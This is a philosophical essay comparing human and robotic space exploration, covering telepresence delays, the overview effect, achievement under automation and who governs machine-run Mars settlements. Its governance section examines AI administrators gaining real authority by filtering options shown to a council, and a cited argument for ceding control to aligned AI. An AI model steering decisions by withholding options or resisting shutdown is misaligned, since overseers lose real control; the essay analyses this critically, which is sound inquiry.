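The planetary scientist Ian Crawford claims much wider benefits. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), he starts from Francis Fukuyama's worry that a peaceful, politically unified world would have no great struggles and would produce neither art nor philosophy. Crawford wants such a peace, and thinks exploration could keep it from becoming boring.

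Crawford takes from John Locke the view that all our ideas come from perceiving the world and reflecting on what we perceive. If so, we can't imagine anything wholly new and have to discover it. He adds Karl Popper's division of reality into three "worlds": physical things, subjective experiences, and the products of minds, such as theories and symphonies. Each affects the others. For example, a new observation changes someone's experience, she writes a poem or develops a theory about it, and her work changes how other people see things. He thinks this process would gradually stop without new observations, and that space could supply them endlessly.

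Much of this could happen without astronauts. Crawford argues that telescopes alone often won't reveal whether a distant planet has life, because rocks, oceans and volcanoes can produce the same gases as life. Scientists will need measurements made on the planet itself, but as he says, a spacecraft's instruments can make those, and people needn't go with them.

New views may well inspire new art. Crawford quotes the American scholar Joseph Campbell, who thought during the Apollo programme that any poetry that failed to match the wonder of the new view was now archaic. But Campbell never left Earth, and knew the view only from pictures and reports. If these could impress him that much, an artist might get a good deal from a robot's pictures too.

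Crawford asks at what point in Earth's past, if any, it would have been wrong for aliens to colonise it, and whether an artificially intelligent probe would have rights. Moral philosophers can work on these intriguing questions at home, and Crawford notes that the possibility of alien life is enough to get them started. The question about the probe arises because machines might do the travelling.

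Crawford's political examples are harder to replace. He wonders whether isolated colonies that began as liberal democracies would stay that way, and he hopes that scattered settlements would try out different ways of living. People would have to live under a Martian constitution for several generations to find out whether it works. This is a reason to have residents who run their own affairs, since the residents of a managed town would learn much less. Crawford also includes "post-humans" among the settlers, so he presumably thinks that our successors could run such experiments as well as we could. He expects the main benefits to come from interstellar expansion, because even a civilisation that filled the solar system would eventually run out of novelty.

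### The case for leaving it to robots

Keith Abney argues in "Robots and Space Ethics" (2017) that people should leave space exploration to robots, and may even be morally obliged to. He allows one exception, a colony that would keep humanity alive if Earth were destroyed. As John Danaher explains Abney's reasoning in *Who Should Explore Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), robots don't need air, food, water or gut microbes, radiation harms them less, and nobody dies when a robotic lander crashes on Mars.

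According to Danaher, Crawford believes that people on site could make observations and do experiments that present robots can't. Abney replies that such claims usually depend on what robots can't do yet. *More than machines* raises the subtler worry that an AI built for efficiency might drive past an odd rock that a curious person would stop to look at. That is a fair criticism of a badly designed rover, but engineers could build one that looks for oddities.

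Bramble takes the same side in his book *Lunacy* (2026), which devotes a chapter to each of ten promises made by space enthusiasts. When BBC Sky at Night Magazine asked him for the flimsiest argument for crewed spaceflight, he chose the claim that science needs people in space. He says almost everything we know about the cosmos came from robots and telescopes, which keep getting better, cheaper and safer. He would keep funding them generously and spend the rest of the money on repairing the living world.

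The magazine's reviewer liked the book. Insights' *Before We Colonise Mars, Let's Fix Earth* describes it as a rebuttal of billionaires' space fantasies. The Space Review's *Lunacy* is the least friendly review. Bramble wants all new space activity in the short to medium term to be scientific and run jointly by governments. The reviewer considers this as unrealistic as a city of a million people on Mars within 25 years, and says it would probably rule out useful satellites, such as those for communications and navigation. The reviewer also complains about the book's message of austerity, with less energy and shorter showers, although life in a space settlement would probably be similar.

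These criticisms of Bramble's programme are reasonable, but they aren't about his claim about crews. The reviewer quotes the subtitle "Are Humans Necessary?" and Bramble's answer, "I am not convinced", only to joke that Bramble may not be keen on humanity in general.

Crews could even hinder science. Lowe raises this at the end of her conversation with Dreier, drawing on an article Dreier wrote with James Schwartz. If people build a base on one of Saturn's moons before scientists have studied the surface, the chance to study it undisturbed may be lost permanently. Careless machines could do the same damage, but a base for people would have to be larger than one for machines.

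Bramble and Abney have the better argument about science, at least for the long run. But someone who values being there in person for its own sake can accept that whole argument. Abney therefore also needs an answer to people who simply want to go, and Danaher reports two: they could go as tourists or travel by virtual reality.

Abney accepts that being there in person is worth something, and a tourist on the Moon is as present as any astronaut. But Abney argues that such trips are a luxury, so travellers should pay for them and public money should go to robots or to better causes on Earth.

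Lowe sketches a possible reply, though she admits it would be hard to defend. If a country stopped funding opera and the art died out there, people would lose the chance to know one of the great human achievements, and perhaps they have a right to that chance. If they have a similar right to know space, the state can't excuse itself by pointing to other good uses of the money, just as it can't close the schools to pay for hospitals. But if the right requires that each person have a real chance to go, sending four astronauts doesn't satisfy it. If good pictures and first-hand reports are enough, a few astronauts can satisfy it, and if pictures alone are enough, robots can too.

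### Travelling by headset

Abney also suggests that people could explore through robots, wearing headsets and gloves that let them see and feel what the robots sense. Danaher likes the idea but fears that the time lag would leave us with little more than a passive simulator. This problem gets worse the farther the robot is from its user.

An operator on Earth who sends a command to a robot on the Moon waits about 2.6 seconds to see its response. *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024), a review of research on controlling distant robots through virtual and augmented reality, found that only 28 per cent of the studies it covered explicitly analysed delay. Most of the reported delays under half a second were between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The lunar delay is roughly six to thirteen times as long.

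If an operator on Earth reached for a rock on the Moon and saw the robot's hand move 2.6 seconds later, she would soon learn to move and wait. She could also leave the fine movements to the machine, which engineers call supervisory control. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes a study in which sixteen people in their twenties tried ways of controlling a simulated arm on a lunar rover, including picking tasks by looking at them. One team in the 2024 review gave up live control because of the delay between Earth and Moon. An operator can therefore almost be immersed on the Moon while acting there, but she does less herself as the machine gets better at handling the delay.

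If you control a robot on Mars from Earth, you wait between 6 and 45 minutes to see the result of each command. If its camera has to turn when you turn your head, the new view takes just as long to reach you. Engineers could get round this by having the robot scan the whole valley and send the scan to Earth, where a computer would show it from any angle at once. You could then explore the valley without delay, but you'd be exploring an old recording and couldn't move anything on Mars. Better headsets won't change this, because the delay comes from the speed of light. A crew orbiting a few thousand kilometres above Mars could operate robots on the surface with hardly any delay, but they would first have to make nearly the whole journey.

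Quartz's writer thinks something would be missing even if the delay were no problem. The crowds in front of the *Mona Lisa* and the queues near the top of Everest are offered as evidence that people value the real thing. Someone who wants to stand on Mars doesn't get what she wants from a simulation, even one that feels exactly the same, though a hedonist would say it was just as good.

If you spent an afternoon on the Moon by headset and then learned that the link had failed and you had been seeing a computer-generated landscape, you would probably feel cheated. That suggests you wanted contact with the actual Moon as well as the sensations. A working link would have given you that contact, so the disappointment is a good reason to prefer live telepresence to a simulator, but a much weaker reason to travel in person. A headset can't put your own body on the Moon, where you would feel your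 weight, be in physical danger, and be unable to leave when you got tired.

### What seeing Earth does to astronauts

Some astronauts say that seeing Earth from space changed them. They describe awe at the planet's beauty, alarm at how thin its atmosphere looks, and a sense of connection with everyone on it. The writer Frank White named this the "overview effect" in 1987. If the view reliably made people more caring, that would support the half of step 2 about changing for the better.

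In *The overview effect and counselling psychology*, Nezami (2017) interviewed seven NASA astronauts and found common themes of strong attachment to Earth, awe, spirituality and solidarity. Voski (2019), in *The Ecological Significance of the Overview Effect*, interviewed thirteen career astronauts and one space tourist about their environmental attitudes and habits, and concluded that the experience had improved both. One interviewee, the Austrian Franz Viehböck, has said that he wasn't very active on environmental matters before and now makes much more conscious decisions. The Conversation's *Seeing Earth from space changes you* describes astronauts who were puzzled that the view made them feel more significant, not less. They may have felt this way because they felt part of something larger.

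These interviews can't show that seeing Earth caused the change, though there is no reason to doubt the astronauts' sincerity. Viehböck flew in 1991, nearly three decades before Voski finished her thesis, and many people who stayed on the ground also became more concerned about the environment in those years. Astronauts are an unusual group, and those who agree to talk about the overview effect may be the ones it affected most. They also came home famous, and many had heard what astronauts are supposed to feel. *Creating Ambassadors of Planet Earth* notes that the effect varies with traits such as religiousness. Questioning astronauts before and after their flights, along with backup crews who trained for the same missions but didn't fly, would provide more convincing evidence.

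Virtual reality at least allows controlled experiments. *Observing the earth from space* (van Horen, Meijers and colleagues, 2024) reports two. In one, 145 students spent seven minutes watching Earth from space in a headset, flying through stars in a headset, or doing space puzzles on paper. Those who watched Earth felt more as if they were in space than those who did the puzzles, but they did not feel closer to Earth, choose more sustainable groceries or give more to a conservation charity.

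The other experiment used 15-minute sessions and 304 students. Each said how much of a possible €25 prize they would give away:

| What the students did | Average sense of being there (1 to 7) | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Watched Earth, with music and a spoken meditation | 4.60 | €16.13 |
| Watched Earth, with music | 4.38 | €12.23 |
| Watched Earth, with white noise | 4.26 | €11.96 |
| Watched shifting patterns in a headset | 3.58 | €13.20 |
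| Read news articles | 3.47 | €13.26 |

Again, students who watched Earth had a stronger sense of being there. Those who saw it with the meditation gave more than those who saw it without, but the difference between the meditation group and students who never saw Earth could easily be chance. Since the meditation was about how humans are related to Earth, its words may have affected giving more than the view did. The groups did not differ in how much meat or dairy they ate over the next six days.

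A supporter of sending people could say that the headset failed because it isn't the real thing. A sceptic could say that the view doesn't change anyone much and that the astronauts' stories have other explanations. The experiments fit both explanations, because nobody sent a comparison group of students into orbit. Headsets can produce strong feelings, though these needn't lead to lasting change. In *Are You Awed Yet*, several of the sixteen participants called the scenes breathtaking, and one said that time had stopped.

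Nezami and Ferre (2026) suggest in *Space Oddity* that a headset might leave out the effects of weightlessness. The brain uses gravity as a fixed point when it works out where the body is. Without it, they suggest, the boundary between self and world may loosen, which could help produce the overview effect. They compare this to the effects of psychedelic drugs, though the cause is different. Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. If it is right, even a perfect picture would not be enough to reproduce the full effect on Earth, but people living on the Moon or Mars, where there is some gravity, might miss part of it too.

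### Passengers and visitors

The argument from presence does not require people to be in charge. A tourist whose capsule flies itself can feel awe, see the whole Earth and tell her friends about it afterwards. The residents of a managed town can do the same, so anyone who thinks such a town lacks something important needs a reason other than presence.

The argument also gives little support to large settlements. Much of the benefit to people at home comes through testimony, and a few good witnesses can provide most of it. Twelve people have walked on the Moon. A thirteenth could tell us something new, especially if she were a poet, but the ten-thousandth would probably add very little.

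Earlier travellers don't use up the experience of being in space, since each new arrival has it for herself. But it may fade as space becomes familiar. Lowe is delighted that live pictures from space are now so ordinary that people scroll past them on their phones, and a child born on Mars might pay as little attention to the red plain outside the window.

The overview effect would be hard to experience on Mars, because Earth would be a point of light. *Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* reports that watching Earth is one of the favourite pastimes of people in orbit. It also warns of a "disappearing Earth" phenomenon on longer journeys, in which homesickness, low mood and apathy grow as the planet recedes. If the goal is for more people to experience the overview effect, a hotel a few hundred kilometres above Earth would serve it better than a settlement on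 Mars.

Visitors, however, can't learn what it is like to grow up on Mars, or to grow old there among people who have never seen a forest, and Crawford's political experiments also need residents. For those purposes, a human town would be worth more than any number of short trips. But we could learn most of this from one town, or a handful if we want to compare ways of living, and none would need to grow very large.

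## Whether machine-built expansion is a human achievement

A team that lands a rover on Mars does something extremely hard without leaving Earth, while a tourist on the Moon may only have bought a ticket. Achievement is therefore a reason for wanting people involved that is separate from human presence in space. If achievement has value for its own sake, we need to know how much of the work machines can take over before the result is no longer a human achievement.

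### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), summarising her account in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about its product. An acorn's growth into an oak is a process with a product, but nobody would call the oak the acorn's achievement. The product doesn't have to be worth anything. Standing on top of Everest helps nobody, yet the first ascent by Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay was a great achievement.

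Difficulty depends on who is acting and on the method. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people, and reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement for anyone. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains that requiring competence rules out flukes such as a lottery win, which is very unlikely but takes no skill. Bradford allows for some luck. The scientists who developed penicillin had plenty of it and still deserve the credit. A Mars landing with a one-in-three chance of success would also be an achievement, as long as the team knew what it was doing.

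Bradford uses perfectionism to explain how difficulty can add value, even though people usually avoid it. She holds that people live well by using certain capacities, including the will, and difficult activities make them use the will a great deal. Competence makes them use their reason as well, and a useful product adds further value.

If difficulty is good, people seem to have a reason to wash their clothes by hand. Bradford accepts that this would be an achievement, though people should usually leave the laundry to a machine because they have more valuable things to achieve. She points out that many people already bake bread or brew beer when they could buy better. These hobbies support her only in part, because people who bake for fun have chosen something absorbing, and few of them would be pleased if the oven broke and made baking harder.

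President John F. Kennedy appealed to difficulty in 1962, when he said that America had chosen to go to the Moon "not because they are easy, but because they are hard", referring to this and other goals. Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees are not persuaded, according to Reason's *The End of Astronauts* (2022), a review of their book. They note that America and Europe could have replaced the Hubble Space Telescope seven times for what they spent on five crewed missions to repair it. The repairs were magnificent feats, done in stiff gloves and bulky suits. Their difficulty may have given them a value that launching replacements would have lacked, but it is hard to believe that this value was worth several telescopes.

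### How machines weaken the claim

In November 2019 Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at the board game Go, retired because he could no longer compete with machines. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten him 4–1 three years earlier. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) use his story to introduce the "achievement gap", in which something good happens but nobody clearly deserves the praise. It is the counterpart of the "responsibility gap" that philosophers already discuss, in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Danaher and Nyholm focus mainly on work and judge an achievement by four conditions.

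They first argue that, other things being equal, a more valuable result makes a greater achievement, though a result of no particular value, such as a win at Go, can count too. Automation tends to leave people with tasks whose results matter less. Someone who used to build cars may end up maintaining the robots that build them, much as a road crew sets up a musician's equipment.

A person also deserves credit for an outcome only if they played a significant part in causing it, and not merely by luck. Machines almost by definition threaten to reduce that part, since companies buy them to do what workers did before.

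Achievement also depends on how demanding the work is, in effort, time, attention and stress. Danaher and Nyholm don't think an achievement always has to be demanding. If Mozart could write an opera with less effort than a lesser composer, it might be no less of an achievement. People also don't earn extra praise by making a job harder for no reason. But more demanding work is usually a greater achievement, and labour-saving machines exist to make work less demanding.

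The remaining condition is voluntariness. We give people more credit for what they choose to do, though someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm don't expect automation to affect this condition much.

How much people lose depends on how they share the work with machines. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm has lost the part of the job that took thought. A supervisor who plans what the machines will do keeps much more, but only a few people get such jobs. Even supervisors can lose some credit. AlphaGo's designers, for example, can't claim its moves as their own, because those moves surprised them.

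*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply in the same journal, shares the general concern about meaningful work but finds several ambiguities in talk of achievement gaps. It matters whether automation only removes particular achievements or leaves people with fewer overall. For example, a driller replaced by a robot may go on to design a city.

Unlike Danaher and Nyholm, Bradford holds that an achievement must be difficult. On both accounts, engineers who find an easy way to settle Mars can count as having achieved something, because finding it would probably be very hard. On Bradford's account, though, people who later use that method achieve much less.

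### From Apollo to self-replicating probes

The two accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. In the last case in the table, people launch a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. They never direct it or its descendants again.

| Case | Value of the result | Human causal role | Cost to people | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Knowledge, prestige and a first visit to another world | Large, both on the ground and in flight | Very high, including deaths | Yes |
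| Rover steered from Earth | Knowledge | Large, as long as the team chooses what to study | Years of work, but no danger | Yes |
| Robot-built town | A place for people to live | Large for the designers, small for the residents until they move in | High for the designers, lower for the residents | Yes, except for children born there |
| Probes never directed again | Depends on what they build and for whom | Large until launch, then none | High until launch, then none | Yes, for those who launch them |

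Apollo depended on a computer that helped to navigate and controlled the lander's engine. When Neil Armstrong took over near the surface to steer past a field of boulders, the computer still turned his hand movements into thruster firings. *Human and Robotic Exploration* (2006), from a NASA history, calls this close link between people and machines one of the most significant aspects of spaceflight. The computer's role hardly reduces the human achievement, because people had written its programs and knew what each part was for, whereas AlphaGo's designers had no such understanding of its moves.

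NASA also protected the pilots' share of the work. In the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. machine*, NASA's chief historian, Bill Barry, attributes the active role given to the test pilots who became America's first astronauts mainly to their self-image and influence, and less to doubts about the automatic systems. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The End Of The Cult Of The Astronaut*, NASA later made sure that the space shuttle couldn't fly without a crew, because it feared that automation would undermine the astronauts' primacy. If so, some of the crews' work was hard for no good reason, and Danaher and Nyholm would give them no extra credit for it. Bradford might give them some, since mountaineers also choose to climb when they could take a helicopter.

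A rover mission has no astronaut, but a human team still chooses where to drive and which rocks to test, so its members can claim a discovery much as an astronomer can claim a comet she found with a telescope. But Danaher suggests in his Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) article on Abney that people may soon control little and just watch. If a rover picks the valley, the rock and the test by itself, the team can still be proud of the rover, but the discovery is less clearly theirs.

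The residents of the robot-built town did nothing to build their homes, so they can't take credit for the construction. However, Bradford counts raising a family and subsistence farming as achievements, and the residents will still have plenty of difficult things to do, including governing the town. In the managed town, they would lose the achievement of governing but keep the rest.

### Credit for worlds the designers never see

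The first team to build a working self-replicating probe will have achieved something enormous, even if they never hear from it again. It doesn't follow that they will deserve credit for every world its descendants reach.

Suppose every probe is an exact copy of the first, following a plan its designers worked out in advance for mining an asteroid and building a factory there. The designers can claim what the thousandth probe builds, as an author can claim the thousandth copy of her book. But each new factory isn't a further achievement for them, any more than another printing is for the author, because they faced all their difficulties before the launch.

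Now suppose the probes redesign themselves. Each one builds two improved versions, and each redesign keeps nine tenths of the remaining human decisions. After 37 generations, one original probe would have about 137 billion (2³⁷) descendants in the newest generation, roughly one for every star in the galaxy on a low estimate. Each would keep about 2 per cent (0.9³⁷) of the original human decisions.

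Credit needn't shrink in proportion to that share, because a few founding ideas might account for most of what the probes achieve. But the designers could no longer explain why the probes do what they do. They would be like Einstein's teachers, who helped shape him but did not discover relativity.

The machines might then deserve the credit themselves if they are conscious. Danaher and Nyholm borrow a definition of effort as the capacity to overcome aversive experiences. Machines that experience nothing make no effort in this sense, and it is hard to see what Bradford could count as an exercise of the will. Such machines could therefore fill the galaxy with factories without anyone at the site achieving anything. Conscious machines might have wills and difficulties of their own, so an AI civilisation could contain many achievements that belonged to the machines rather than to us.

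*A small step for machinekind?* says it will probably be hard to persuade people that AI explorers represent us as human ones would. It suggests that resisting the idea might be a mistake if the AI really continued our culture, perception and values. We could then be proud of the machines as grandparents are proud of a grandchild. But grandparents can be proud of what a grandchild achieves without having achieved it themselves, so our pride in the machines would not show that their expansion was a human achievement.

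### Wanting to do things and wanting them done

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), bears on why anyone should care about doing things. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Once inside, you don't know you are there. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with a reality that people haven't made.

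Someone in the machine could feel all the triumph of the first landing on Mars without ever landing there. If that seems worse than really landing, then something matters besides the feeling of achievement. Our reluctance to plug in is imperfect evidence for this, since we may prefer the life we already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay.

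Even if Nozick is right, automated expansion isn't much like an experience machine. Its towns and factories would be real, and people could know who had built them. Nozick briefly mentions something closer, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result you would have produced yourself. He found these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. Suppose one of them founds the town on Mars that you would have spent forty years founding. Its residents are just as well off, but you didn't found it. You also have those forty years for something else, and whether you have lost anything on balance depends partly on how you use them.

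Most people, however, were never going to found a town on Mars, and whether an engineer or a robot founds it makes no difference to what they have done themselves. A person who says "we" went to the Moon may be claiming a share in what others did. *Was going to space a good idea* (Gorman, 2023) recounts that Aldous Huxley objected to this in 1963, saying that the emissaries in space came from Western urban-industrial society, not from humans as a species. If the whole species can claim Apollo because some of its members did the work, it can presumably claim the first self-replicating probe for the same reason.

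### A project with no last step

Danaher calls the Apollo 11 plaque, which says the astronauts came "in peace for all mankind", a lie or at best a half truth, because America went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. He still defends a hopeful case for human spaceflight in a lecture on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2019). He doubts that survival gives people a pressing reason to go into space soon, and prefers what he calls the utopian argument, that going would help people live better.

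Danaher follows the philosopher Christopher Yorke in treating utopia as a horizon, where people keep finding ways to improve their lives but never reach a perfect society. Space suits this because there is always somewhere further to go. Crawford argues that new discoveries would also keep science, art and philosophy moving. Groups that disagree about how to live could each have their own habitat. *Prospects for Utopia in Space* connects the horizon idea to Frederick Turner's "frontier thesis" of 1893 and to the advice that people should keep taking on challenging environments. This idea is close to Bradford's view of difficulty.

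Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) sets out Yorke's stronger claim that space exploration might be the only way to keep the horizon open. This seems doubtful, since mathematics and music have no obvious limit either. Danaher raises the objection that people would do better to explore virtual worlds and changes to human biology, and says he ends up endorsing a version of it in his book *Automation and Utopia*. In the lecture, he replies that people could pursue all of these projects at once and that each might help the others.

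Whichever horizon people choose, the project has to belong to someone. If machines pushed the frontier outwards for ever while people stayed at home and lost interest, there would always be another star to visit, but human life would not be getting any better. For that, people would have to learn from what the machines found and decide what to try next. They could do much of this through a supervised outpost, at least within the solar system. Danaher's case therefore supports people taking part in the expansion more than it supports their building it themselves or being there.

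In *Taking Aristotle to the Moon and Beyond*, the space policy specialist G. Ryan Faith (2024) draws on Aristotle's word for an end or purpose, *telos*, to distinguish "telic" aims, which people can complete, from "atelic" activities, which have no endpoint. Landing on the Moon is telic, while exploring the universe is atelic. Apollo had a clear goal, a deadline and a rival, so the first landing removed the reason for going. NASA then cancelled three of the nine missions it had planned to fly after Apollo 11. Faith fears that a base at the lunar south pole could lose its purpose in the same way unless it also serves something open-ended, such as science. *A Space Future Both Visionary and Grounded*, a reply to Faith in Issues in Science and Technology, is less hopeful about philosophy's influence, because Congress reviews NASA's budget and priorities every year and both kinds of aim will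 therefore get caught up in domestic politics.

Achievements in Bradford's sense are telic, since each ends in a product. An open-ended activity can contain many of them, as a scientist's career contains many discoveries. But someone who values exploring for its own sake has no reason to want it over quickly, so she won't count it against human explorers that machines would reach the same places sooner. She doesn't have to insist on astronauts, though. One of Faith's examples of the atelic spirit is the golden record of Earth's sounds that each uncrewed Voyager probe carries out of the solar system.

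### Courage, skill and stature

In a talk summarised in Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, July 20, 2025* (2025), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that full automation could deny people inspiring experiences and the chance to develop virtues such as courage. It might also make them less skilled, more dependent and readier to shirk responsibility. Nielsen, in *Heroic Virtues in Space Exploration*, similarly sees the dangers of space as an opportunity, because scientists who work there will need physical courage and a lot of patience. In *The Consolations of Outer Space*, Damage writes that Artemis II moved so many people partly because of the courage of its crew, whom they saw working at the limit of human ability.

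Courage alone is a poor reason to send people into danger. We admire firefighters, but nobody would remove a building's sprinklers to give them more chances to be brave. Courage is most admirable when there is some other reason to face the danger, and that reason disappears when a machine can do the job just as well. People who want the danger for its own sake, as some climbers do, could still go at their own risk.

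The loss of skill is more serious because it can happen without anyone choosing it. If machines fix every leak in a habitat for two generations, the residents may no longer know how to do it themselves. They would lose the achievements that depend on those skills and be in trouble if the machines broke down. This is a reason to keep people in practice, but they don't have to do all the work. Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for settling Mars, told the same meeting that AI would make small colonies much more productive but could cause mental atrophy. He wants education to preserve the basics.

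Hannah Arendt had a deeper doubt. In 1963 the editors of the Encyclopaedia Britannica asked her, Huxley and three others whether the conquest of space had increased or diminished man's stature. According to Gorman, Arendt thought science had learned to handle nature as if from a point outside Earth. From far enough away, all human culture would look like one large biological process, and scientists would study people as statistical patterns, like laboratory rats. If we ever came to see ourselves this way, she wrote, human stature would "have been destroyed" rather than just lowered.

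Arendt's worry applies to machines at least as much as to astronauts, since telescopes and probes also give us the distant view. A settler on Mars who has to mend the heating and get on with her neighbours might be less tempted by that view than someone watching the expansion on a screen. But people can take the distant view without giving up the close one. Climbing Everest is just as hard when a satellite picture shows the climbers as dots.

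Danaher thinks Arendt also worried that people who scatter through space would lose their shared history. He replies that European expansion seems to have strengthened national and European identity. This is a poor example, because many colonies broke away, and the people the settlers displaced had little reason to share that identity.

### The first town and the thousandth

Bradford says that learning to drive is an achievement but driving on an ordinary day is not. Similarly, the founders of the hundredth town on Mars would probably achieve less than the founders of the first. The first founders would have to solve problems that nobody had faced before, while the later ones would have manuals, suppliers and experienced staff.

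The New Atlantis offers a more hopeful comparison with sport, which is repetitive and bound by rules but still lets people admire excellence. Routine spaceflight could do the same. But sport stays difficult because opponents keep improving, whereas settling Mars wouldn't keep getting harder. New kinds of world would bring new problems for a while, especially around other stars, though machines that had learned from earlier settlements might solve most of them before people arrived.

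Total achievement depends more on how many people there are than on how many worlds they occupy. A million settlers who learn trades, raise children and run for office would achieve a great deal, but they could have done most of it on Earth. The achievements possible only in space, such as the first landing on a planet or the first town to grow all its own food, come early and go to few people. If machines do the building, even fewer people can take credit for the construction.

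This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that human direction adds some value to every settlement. Suppose instead that achievement adds a single amount, *V*, to the whole expansion. If machines found *a* settlements in the time that people found *h*, and each is worth *w* anyway, human-directed expansion produces more total value only when

*V* > (*a* − *h*)*w*.

With 10 human-directed settlements against 100 automated ones, *V* has to be worth more than 90 settlements. With 1,000 against 10,000, it has to be worth more than 9,000, even though machines are still only ten times as fast. A modest *V* is enough only if *w* is close to zero, as in an empty industry. But people may not have to choose between the two kinds of expansion. They could found the first few towns themselves, leave the rest to machines, and still have most of the achievement space offers.

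## Who decides in a settlement run by machines

People who founded the first few towns and left the rest to machines would keep most of the achievement. But people might also move into some of the later towns, and someone or something would then have to govern those towns. In the managed town, machines govern, and the residents can't overrule or remove them. Hedonists have no objection to this town, and its residents are as present on Mars as anyone could be, so if something is wrong with it, the fault must lie in who decides.

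### Running a life and running a town

Personal autonomy is one person's control over her own life, such as what work she does, whom she marries and whether she leaves. Self-government is a group's standing ability to make and revise the decisions that shape its common life. People can have either without the other. The subject of an easygoing king may choose her job and her religion but have no say over taxes. In a strict commune, a member may vote on everything and still have her job chosen for her by the majority.

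Suppose the managed town's machines set the oxygen level, ration the food, assign the jobs and write the laws. Assigning jobs takes away residents' personal autonomy. A gentler administration could let them choose their own jobs, which would improve their lives but wouldn't give them self-government, because the machines could take that choice away again. The loss is less obvious when machines set the oxygen level, because most people would happily leave that to an engineer they could dismiss.

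### Approval without control

If the residents elect a council and the machines submit every decision to it, the council has formal authority, but the machines may still have real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole defined formal authority as the right to decide, and argued that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI that helps organisations make decisions. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still approve the decisions.

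The machines can make most of a decision without giving the settlement's council any false information. If they find forty ways to enlarge the greenhouses and show the council three, the council may have a lively debate and a close vote, but the machines will already have ruled out the other thirty-seven.

For its approval to mean much, the council must understand a proposal well enough to ask what is missing from it. It must be able to revise both the proposal and the machines' instructions. It must also be able to stop the machines without killing everyone, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If shutting down the administration would also cut off the air supply, the council can't use its right to do so.

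The residents needn't all become engineers. People on Earth govern themselves without understanding power stations, because they can consult experts who disagree with each other and replace the ones they don't trust. A second set of machines, built by a different firm and answerable to the residents, might provide some of the same checks, but only if the residents can act on what they find.

### Safe, content and overruled

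There are two complaints to make about the managed town. One is that its residents are worse off, which depends on whether autonomy or governing belongs in a good life. The other is that the arrangement wrongs them even if their lives go very well:

1. Anyone who holds power over other people that they can't check or remove dominates them, however kindly he uses it.
2. The machines, or whoever set them up, hold such power over the residents.
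3. It is wrong to dominate adults who could govern themselves.
4. So the managed town wrongs its residents.

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination. The usual illustration is a slave who remains unfree even though his master is kind and never interferes. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency*, a speculative essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Pettit's idea to space habitats. A Martian miner may have enough food and a decent room, but if he can't change jobs, get independent information, leave or take part in government, he is a prisoner of the network he depends on. The essay adds that this could happen without any particular person exercising the power.

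If the machines have no minds, their rule might be like a storm, which has power over a sailor but doesn't dominate him. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), however, considers an AI assistant that won't let its user buy meat, and argues that if this is coercion, the main coercer is whoever chose the assistant's values. On that view, the residents have a complaint against the people who built the administration. The complaint could still hold if those people died a century ago on another planet, just as someone who buries a landmine can wrong a child born after his death.

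The usual reply is that good results are what matter, and machines may produce better ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that if AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. It compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

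This reply is strong in a town where a bad decision about a valve can kill people. Suppose the council's mistakes would cause five extra deaths a year among ten thousand residents. Each resident would then have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from such a mistake over an eighty-year life. Someone could reasonably refuse to accept that risk for self-government. But residents wouldn't usually have to choose between controlling everything and controlling nothing. They could leave the valves to the machines, keep control of the laws, and avoid most of the deaths.

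The comparison with a ten-year-old also supports the reply less than it seems to. We overrule children partly so that they will live long enough to decide for themselves, and we teach them how. A guardian who planned to overrule someone for life would need a much stronger justification.

Consent is a stronger defence, at least for the founders. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2015) observes that people at polar research stations accept strict hierarchies to do science there, but that few of them live there permanently. A volunteer who can go home after the winter has agreed to much less than one who signs up for life and can't foresee most of the decisions she is accepting.

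### Children born in the managed town

The residents' children have not agreed to any of the settlement's terms. In an earlier work, which Stephen Baxter quotes in his chapter of the same book, Cockell wrote that children born in space would be "the first humans to be reared in cages".

Defenders of the managed town can answer that nobody chooses where to be born, and that a child born in Norway never agreed to Norwegian law. But when she grows up, she can vote to change the law or move to Portugal, and the managed town's children can do neither. Children in the robot-built town can vote, though they may not be able to leave either, since passage to Earth could be scarce and nobody knows how well a body raised in Martian gravity would cope. If they can't leave, the vote matters more to them than to the Norwegian, because it is their only remedy for laws they object to.

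The machines could perhaps ask each resident to consent to their rule at eighteen, but she might say yes because they raised her and she knows nothing else. If most residents say no and nothing changes, asking them was only a ceremony. If the machines step down, the residents had the power to remove them all along. Consent that people can withdraw together is much the same as self-government, so such a settlement was never really run by machines.

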